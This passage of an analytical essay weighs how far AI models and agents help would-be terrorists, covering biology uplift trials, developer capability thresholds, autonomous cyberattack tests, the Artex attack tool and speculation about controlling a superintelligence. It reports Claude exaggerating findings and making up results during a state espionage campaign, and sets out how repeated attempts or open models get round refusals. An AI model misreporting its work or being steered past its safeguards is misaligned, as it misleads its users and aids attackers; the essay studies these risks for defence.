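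Amodei asks readers to picture AI as a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks AI this powerful could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. That is closer to superintelligence than to human-level AI. The argument about weapons requires much less capability, because an AI with the knowledge of one good virologist and the patience of a good teacher might be enough. But the plotter must get past the model's safeguards or find a model without any, and a beginner must be able to do the rest of the work with coaching.

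In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND treat AGI as plausible enough to plan for, without predicting when it will arrive. One of their five problems is that AGI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. They accept that knowing how to build such a weapon is a long way from building one. But they worry that AI might make up for a lack of expertise while other obstacles are also shrinking, because biotechnology is getting cheaper and easier.

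A human-level AI without safeguards would be roughly like an expert willing to help a terrorist by video call at any hour. A beginner with that help would learn faster and avoid many mistakes, but would still have to find somewhere to work, obtain materials, do the work by hand and keep it secret.

Expert advice helps more with some weapons than with others. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which states guard closely and a small group could hardly make. Chemical weapons are easier to make, but killing thousands of people takes large quantities. A contagious disease spreads without further work by the attacker, so a small group could in principle do enormous harm with one. Most research on AI and mass-casualty weapons therefore concerns biology.

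Some evidence comes from chemistry. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI creates a biological weapon") reports that a drug-discovery system used in reverse can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. That system was narrow AI, and it produced only a list, so someone would still have to make one of the molecules in quantity.

### What the experiments found

The first controlled studies found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several. In a 2024 RAND exercise, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with an AI model and the internet and others with the internet alone, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and those with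 GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. All these models are now more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts, according to a METR blog post (2026).

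The virologists' low score is a reason to be cautious about the test. They answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, yet they run experiments for a living, so practical competence must depend heavily on things the test leaves out. A model that scores twice as high as they did isn't necessarily twice as useful in a laboratory.

Models also help beginners with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Experts with only the internet had also answered four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

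In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial of AI assistance with work at a laboratory bench. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that represented the work of building a virus. Everyone first had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but nobody taught them how to do the laboratory work. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without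 the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. METR reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat in response.

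The detailed results are less reassuring than the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success less likely or more than twice as likely.

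So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed the core tasks and only five in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. But the trial does make it unlikely that the models of that summer had a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in successes.

Before the trial, experts disagreed about how often an untrained person could do this work at all. In the internet group, five out of 76 people managed it in eight weeks without AI or a teacher, although they did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide what they were doing.

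Two smaller laboratory studies from 2025 add little. One involved ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, five of whom could use an AI model. Those five tended to do better, but the sample was far too small to be sure. The other, an eight-person study by Anthropic, found no evidence that AI helped.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, November 2026) describes the newest trial, which involved no laboratory work. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Graders checked the plans for 14 things a workable plan should contain. Beam users' plans scored lower, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, the trial tested whether releasing Beam would add to the help people can already get from Kimi K3. Even if it clearly would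 not, both models could still be unsafe.

### Why written tests and laboratory trials diverge

A written test gives the model a well-formed question with all the relevant details, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. METR points out that 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold and move things, which is hard to explain in text.

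Bad advice contributed to the gap, along with the more obvious explanation, a lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made poor lab technique look like the main problem.

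According to their notebooks, many of the 56 participants had asked for both right and wrong materials, and some then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the earlier figure. Some of the difference may be because more able participants were better at both planning and laboratory work, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that people with a bad plan might have failed even with a good one. But a sizeable part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill was a failure to plan correctly with the AI's help.

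How far the 2025 result applies to the models of late 2026 depends on why the beginners failed. A better chatbot could change a lot if the earlier one misled them, but would change little if they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They think a new trial could find greater uplift. This is still a prediction, because nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

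It is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with the technology. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which companies launched four new leading models. METR proposes a trial roughly every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. This schedule suits closed models better than open-weight ones, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release if a later trial finds a problem.

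Recent models also have weaknesses that would matter in a laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked which experiment to run next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice would not know that the agent needed one.

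The test has limits as evidence about weapons. Its criteria come from what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. Someone copying a known method also has fewer open decisions than a drug researcher. But routine work can also go wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, warns that older tests rely on images chosen for publication, so they may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day.

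The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but a poor guide to the most that current models could do. The direction of change is fairly clear, since newer models make fewer errors and depend less on skilful questioning, but the size of the change is unknown.

### What developers have concluded

Anthropic has published the most detailed findings about its own models. It uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

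In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for previous models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September, Anthropic reached the same overall conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave the same overall conclusion for Opus 5.5 and described weaknesses that limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts.

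Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on scientific problems. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the projects probably would not have worked. The model could search the literature and analyse data very quickly, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

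Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees but complains that the company has not made clear what score would have changed its decision.

In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stronger biological and chemical safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but could not rule it out.

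Anthropic's CB-1 finding does not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly help novices complete the work. The trial used older models, and a company that waits for proof of uplift may release a dangerous model in the meantime. Anthropic also relies largely on other kinds of evidence. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used expert testing, trials in which people wrote plans, and automated tests. These can show that a model gives good advice, but not that a person could carry it out.

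A developer that judges its own model has reason to understate the danger, because it wants to release the model, but also to overstate it, because a claim of dangerous capability advertises the model. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments.

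### The sceptics' objections

MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists think current precautions are enough. Their best-known argument is that a chatbot cannot pass on tacit skill, which Aum Shinrikyo's lead biologist lacked despite his scientific training.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They and four colleagues at SecureBio, with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, estimate how long a beginner would need to learn each skill.

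| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Many people already have the easier skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and each year thousands of students take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biology. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to serious harm needs only these basic skills, and that expert judgement, though hard to acquire, is often unnecessary.

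The disagreement is about that last claim, and Active Site's trial provides some evidence for each side. Nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks, so some people can learn the basic skills in two months, but the other 144 did not, despite a good laboratory and plenty of time. A human-level AI that could watch a beginner work and correct mistakes would provide something close to supervision, and SecureBio estimates that supervision cuts the time for manual techniques from weeks to days. Such an AI might also supply some of the judgement in the lower rows of the table, but the LabBench results suggest that the models of September 2026 could not do so reliably.

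Another objection is that advice does not provide materials or equipment. The trial could not test this, because participants had a laboratory and could choose supplies from a stock list. An AI adviser would not have made Aum Shinrikyo's purchases look less suspicious. The objection is close to decisive for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for biology, where much of the equipment has ordinary uses and prices are falling, as Mitre and Predd point out. Screening orders for synthetic genes still makes some materials harder to get.

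Sceptics also doubt that a terrorist group could organise such a project, given how badly Aum Shinrikyo managed its own. AI could weaken this objection by reducing the number of people a project needs, since one person working with a model has no disloyal colleagues or chain of command. An AI adviser could also give a leader like Shoko Asahara bad news that subordinates would be afraid to deliver, but this is a weaker reply because he could ignore it.

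But that person would need unusual persistence. In the trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, even though they faced no danger and had nothing to hide. If Amodei is right that people drawn to mass murder tend to lack discipline, that also counts against his conclusion, because they lack more than expertise. AI can explain a procedure to an unstable person, but it can't easily make him repeat it for months after it fails. A human-level AI might do more to keep him going, as a good coach would.

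The last objection is that hardly anyone tries to build mass-casualty weapons, because most groups get what they want from guns and bombs. But attempts may be rare partly because people expect to fail. If AI made success look achievable, more people might try, and the past rate of attempts would be a poor guide to the future rate. Even then, not everyone with a violent grievance would switch to biology.

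In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of Active Site's trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The likelihood would also double if only a quarter of the risk rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). The forecasters evidently thought that other obstacles, or people other than novices, accounted for much of the danger.

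A broader survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced more alarming numbers. The 272 AI experts surveyed in late 2025 gave weapons and cyberattacks that use AI, on average, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical measures to reduce the risk. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack would count. The category also includes attacks by states. The survey shows that experts take the subject seriously, but it isn't a forecast of bioterrorism.

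### Novices and trained people

Public debate has focused on novices because they are numerous and have the most to learn. A trained biologist needs less help, may already work in a laboratory, asks better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. If such a person wanted to build a biological weapon, AI might only have to supply expertise in a single specialty they lacked.

Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether novices or trained people add more to the risk. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and 20 trained people attempt one, each with a 5% chance. Each group would be expected to produce one successful attack, or three if AI tripled both success rates. The trained group would account for half the expected successful attacks with a fiftieth as many people as the novices, and its attacks might be more severe if its members could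 improve on a known weapon.

Trials that score written answers suggest that AI helps trained people. In OpenAI's 2024 study, AI access raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Stronger evidence came in April 2026, when Anthropic tested 33 PhD-level biologists for its report on Mythos Preview. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 for their written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

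*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Legitimate scientists sometimes do research that could also serve a weapons programme, so these scientists' intentions are unclear from the conversations. The cases show that trained people bring such questions to AI models, which trials with undergraduates cannot examine.

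Specialists who study the most extreme outcomes tend to worry more about trained people than about novices. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns the expertise needed for new weapons, and its warning in June was about well-resourced attackers. METR considers teams of experts with AI among the critical cases that researchers have not yet tested properly. People who think the main danger is a large rise in the number of people able to copy a known weapon still worry more about novices.

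The research does not match these priorities. Several laboratory trials have tested novices, but nobody appears to have published one in which trained biologists worked with and without AI. METR explains that such trials would be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and an experiment that showed how much AI helps with a new weapon could produce dangerous knowledge.

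## What changes when AI can do the work itself?

Someone who learns from a chatbot how to do a job must still do it or find somebody who will. An AI agent can do parts of the job itself, so it gives a group labour as well as knowledge. Suppose a group wants to send fundraising appeals to 500 possible donors, each in the donor's own language. A chatbot can explain how to do this, but several members might then spend weeks finding the donors and writing to them. An agent could do most of that work overnight, unattended.

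In March 2026 August Pfluger, who chairs the House counterterrorism subcommittee, warned that AI agents could let terrorist activities persist, grow and adapt "with minimal human oversight" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). He said the problem was "not well understood" and asked the Government Accountability Office to study it.

### Fewer recruits, fewer informers

Kempkey and colleagues think agents could carry out chains of tasks that used to pass between specialists, and could shorten some work from weeks to hours. A small group that once needed a translator, a researcher and a programmer might then need only one person who can direct an agent.

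A group that needs fewer recruits has fewer people who might inform on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each member has a 10% chance of exposing a plot, through betrayal or carelessness. A plot with ten members then has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of staying secret. If AI agents replace seven of the ten, the chance rises to 0.9^3, or 73%.

But the agent's provider may notice the plot. If the provider has a 20% chance of noticing, the three-member plot stays secret 58% of the time. At a 50% chance, the figure falls to 36%, and the group is hardly better hidden than it was with ten members. The gain in secrecy therefore depends heavily on how well providers detect misuse, unless the group runs an open-weight model.

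Agents could also make a secret organisation easier to run, because leaders would need fewer of the incriminating reports and receipts that Shapiro describes. An agent cannot steal the group's money, and a leader can check its work without meeting anyone. Agents could also take over computer work from unwitting staff like those at Aum Shinrikyo, who might start to wonder what they were helping to make.

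But recruits supply more than labour. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of Indonesian terrorist networks, which found that personal trust in operational leaders mattered more than ideology. Someone with such loyalty may hide a fugitive or agree to die in an attack, and software cannot replace him. An insurgency such as Boko Haram also needs large numbers of fighters to hold territory, so AI agents would make much less difference to it than to a cell of three.

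Working without recruits also removes a possible source of restraint. A plotter who asks a friend for help risks arrest, and the friend might talk him out of the attack.

### What the cyber tests found

Cyberattacks are the best-measured case of AI agents doing an attacker's work, because the whole job takes place on computers. Testers can safely build a network, let an agent attack it and see whether the attack succeeds.

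The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, runs such tests. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours for the attack's 32 steps. The model finished all of them in three out of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

AISI later built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no way in left on purpose. Building it took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help.

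| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, as it did. Those twelve successes do not prove that it would always succeed.

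Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software protected the network, but no security team was watching for intruders and responding to them, as one would at a large company. A setup error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users and lacked some recent software updates. The technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

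The test also held the models back by giving them only a goal, and AISI thinks a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. AISI did not directly measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test is strong evidence that an agent can replace hours or days of skilled labour for a few hundred dollars, but much weaker evidence that the same agent would defeat an organisation with alert defenders.

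AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model can reach that threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Tests on real products show less consistent performance. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the security company Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% on the first three. Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.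 Three months earlier, AISI's estimate had been eight months.

### How criminals and states have used agents

In the first large documented case of AI doing most of the work in a cyberattack, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and the law firm Paul, Weiss summarises it in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*.

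By the autumn of 2026 criminals were using agents as well. Most public warnings concern Artex, free software that lets almost any language model carry out the stages of a cyberattack. A Chinese security engineer released it in the summer for testing network defences. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states have used it widely. The engineer denied responsibility for users' crimes and withdrew the software in October, but others had already copied it.

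| | Spying campaign disclosed in 2025 | Artex attacks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | One state-sponsored group | Criminals and state-backed groups |
| AI model | Claude, a closed model | Almost any language model |
| Known targets | About 30 organisations | Organisations in at least ten sectors |
| What people did | 10 to 20% of the work | Chose targets and supervised |
| Who could stop it | Anthropic could close the accounts | Nobody can recall every copy |

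The row on human supervision matters because news coverage often describes these attacks as autonomous. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still pick the targets, and that the FBI's latest warning gives neither victims' names nor a count of incidents. That warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), calls the tools "Super Intelligence", but they fall far short of what researchers usually mean by the term.

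Some of the harm is well documented. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes how thieves attacked South Korean financial institutions for money and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

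The two agencies differ on how much skill these tools replace. The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. The NCSC says the attackers have exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the agents' tools offer only what a typical attacker could already get. Both can be right, because they have different users in mind. The tools mainly save time for a state that has its own hackers, but they may give a beginner an ability he never had. Most terrorists are closer to beginners, so they might gain more from such a tool than a state does.

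Yet these public accounts of Artex mention criminals and states without identifying any terrorist group among its users.

### Was it cost or preference?

Glazzard and colleagues observed that terrorists have done little serious damage by cyberattack. The best-known incidents linked to Islamic State were modest or may not have been its work. In 2015 a hacker from Kosovo gave the group personal details of about 1,300 American military and government staff, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. That year, hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" also took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, but French investigators later suspected Russian hackers.

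Financial cost is not a very convincing explanation for why terrorists have made so little use of serious cyberattacks. The attack AISI simulated in April would take a person about 20 hours, which would cost $3,000 at an illustrative rate of $150 an hour. A real attack on a well-defended organisation could cost many times more, but a group that could spend $1.5 million on nuclear material, as al-Qaeda did, could have afforded some hackers.

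Skilled people the group could trust were probably much scarcer than money. A terrorist leader who hires a criminal hacker has to reveal some of the plan to a stranger, who may steal the money or work for the police. An AI agent removes much of that difficulty. If trust was the main obstacle, terrorist cyberattacks should become more common as AI agents improve.

The other explanation is that terrorists prefer different methods. A bomb kills people in public and produces pictures that frighten a wide audience. A cyberattack usually kills nobody, and its victims may mistake it for an ordinary fault. In November 2026, Americans experienced a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights and problems at major banks within a few days. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked any of these disruptions to cyberattacks or AI. If terrorists had caused one, they would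 have had to persuade the public that they were responsible. A group could also claim a fault it did not cause, which would take less effort than an attack.

Attack records fit this explanation. Kempkey and colleagues cite Europol's 2024 figures of 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, eight stabbings and six shootings, while extremists used generative AI for propaganda and hate speech. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also says that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors in general, but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient.

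Terrorist groups' preferences probably explain more of their record on cyberattacks than money does. Criminal gangs with modest budgets have caused great disruption with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so well-funded terrorist groups could have done something similar if they had wanted to badly enough. But preferences depend partly on what seems possible. A group that dismissed cyberattacks when all they could do was deface a website might reconsider if one person with an AI agent could disrupt a service that many people need to stay alive. Interest would still vary, since an extremist who hates modern technology may find disruption satisfying in itself, while one who wants to kill members of a particular community may have no use for it.

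The spread of cheap agents will help show which explanation matters more. If criminals use them for years and terrorists still do not, lack of interest will look much more important than lack of skill. By December 2026, criminals had been using Artex for only about four months, which is far too short to tell.

### Where software agents stop

Most terrorist violence is physical, and software agents cannot yet do much physical work. According to Kempkey and colleagues, agents are least capable at deployment, the stage at which an attacker uses a weapon. Current agents cannot get past chemical purchase screening or enter a guarded building on their own. Even drone attacks require people to obtain and arm the drones.

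A terrorist plot can depend on a single physical step, such as buying weapons. According to Ukraine's security service, Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, planned 15 attacks during the 2016 European football championship. He tried to buy weapons from a Ukrainian serviceman, who reported him. The security service let the purchase go ahead under its control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border. A Ukrainian court convicted him in 2018. An AI agent could have done much of his research and planning, but he would still have needed a seller, who could have reported him.

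AI agents have begun to do some physical work in laboratories. Kempkey and colleagues describe systems that design chemical experiments, run them on robotic equipment and use the results to improve the next one. This could eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill, which still limits what beginners can do in biology. But the experiments took place in laboratories with suitable machines, materials and staff. A terrorist group would have to acquire similar equipment or gain access to someone else's, and either could attract attention.

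An agent might instead get people to do the physical jobs, by ordering goods or hiring workers online. The plotter would not have to meet these people, but they would be no less likely to ask questions. Laws that require sellers to check their customers would still apply, although a seller who deals only with software may find it harder to notice that something is wrong.

The number of people an agent can replace therefore depends on the type of attack. In a cyberattack, one person with an agent might do the work of a whole team. In a bombing, the agent could help with research, messages and money, but people would still do the most dangerous and incriminating work.

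### How well would an agent serve a violent user?

Like a human recruit, an AI agent may refuse an order, make a mistake or keep something that later becomes evidence.

Some of the best closed models now refuse requests more often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get round safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and repeated failures might draw the attention of OpenAI, which sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely.

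A group can avoid those controls by using a different model. The NCSC attributes much of the recent rise in attacks to attackers combining free attack software with "cheap, capable open models" or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The group would probably get less capable help than AISI did, because AISI tested some of the world's strongest models and had special access to them without safeguards. A terrorist in December 2026 can therefore get a fairly capable agent that will not refuse requests, or pay for a better one that often refuses.

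An AI agent's mistakes matter more to some attackers than to others. In the 2025 spying campaign, Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up results, so the hackers had to check its work. Skilled hackers can do that, but a terrorist with no technical training may believe a false report of success. Someone attacking hundreds of networks can tolerate many failures because each attempt takes little effort, but someone planning a single physical attack may have only one chance, which a wrong address or a suspicious order could ruin. An agent might also do things its user never asked for, which would be far more serious with a superintelligence.

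Agents can also leave a lot of evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A provider that stored such a run would have a detailed record of what the agent tried and when. Artex users who avoid commercial providers have left other traces. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of the tool's control panels exposed on the public internet, though some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

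The NCSC also says current attack tools are "noisy", meaning their activity is easy to detect, and warns that future versions may be quieter. An agent can work all night, but for now it may set off alarms that a careful human intruder would avoid.

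## Could terrorists use a superintelligence?

As far as the public record shows, nobody has built a superintelligence, so claims about what terrorists could do with one rest on argument rather than on evidence from trials, arrests or interviews. Tests of today's AI agents help only a little, because a system that far exceeds every human expert might not behave like a faster GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the arguments follow almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, but others depend on guesses about who would build it and whether it would obey its builders.

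### Why its actions would be hard to predict

The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make. If they had, they could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this idea into a proof. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

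In his proof, Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict each specific action, and he accepts that people could still do better than random guessing. One step of the proof is also doubtful, because a person might foresee a decision without being able to reach it alone. For example, an engineer with a second copy of the system could run it first and watch what it did. And in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, a careful child can already play perfectly, so a superintelligence would play no better.

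The best-known reply is *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI safety website Arbital. It agrees that people cannot foresee the exact moves of a more intelligent player, but argues that they can still know something about it. The engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would play to win, so they could predict the result of a game better than any single move.

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess program that picks each move at random, with the probability a spectator would give to Deep Blue making that move. After a strange move, the random program's opponent can expect to win sooner, but Deep Blue's opponent should expect to lose sooner, because the move probably has an advantage that everyone else missed.

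A terrorist leader who received a strange plan from a superintelligence would have trouble telling whether it was brilliant or served some purpose of the system's own, and he could not find out by checking each step. Arbital's reassurance depends on knowing the goal. Chess has a fixed goal that everyone knows, but people may know a superintelligence's goal only vaguely or be wrong about it. Yampolskiy adds that most possible routes to any goal would be unsafe or have bad side effects.

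Police and governments would have a similar problem, since they could not list every attack such a system might devise. Yampolskiy quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics rule out many possible futures, and gives the example that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. An attack would still need energy, materials and time, but police and governments could not work out from that alone which materials it would need or how the system would get them. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the weapons of the twentieth, although the people who built those weapons were no more intelligent than they were.

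In a paper, Alfonseca and colleagues make the broader claim that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. They rely on a 1953 theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible computer program, whether it will do something unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies risks to humanity, replies that engineers need to check only one program, which they can design to be easier to check. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

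CSER's argument is stronger, so mathematics does not rule out a superintelligence that reliably refuses to help terrorists. But CSER accepts that a complex system's behaviour may be too hard to predict in practice, and nobody has yet shown how to build a superintelligence that would reliably refuse.

### Who would control it?

The danger from terrorists depends heavily on whose wishes the system follows. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a range from an AI that obeys its user, to one that usually obeys but refuses to harm other people or break the law, to a "sovereign" AI that acts mainly on its own goals. A sovereign AI would ideally act in humanity's interest, but one that escaped control might not.

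**It obeys whoever holds it.** A terrorist with an obedient superintelligence would be very dangerous, because most of the limits that have kept attacks small would weaken at once, leaving only motive, which the terrorist already has. The system would supply the expertise and do much of the work that now requires recruits. It could probably also get materials in ways no human plotter would think of, and anticipate what investigators would do. Attacks could be attempted more often, succeed more often and do more harm.

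A terrorist group that controlled a superintelligence might want something other than an attack. Most terrorists use violence because they are too weak to get what they want by other means, and such a group would no longer be weak. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that an extremist leader might release a superintelligence he believed shared his ideology, to rule the world rather than destroy it.

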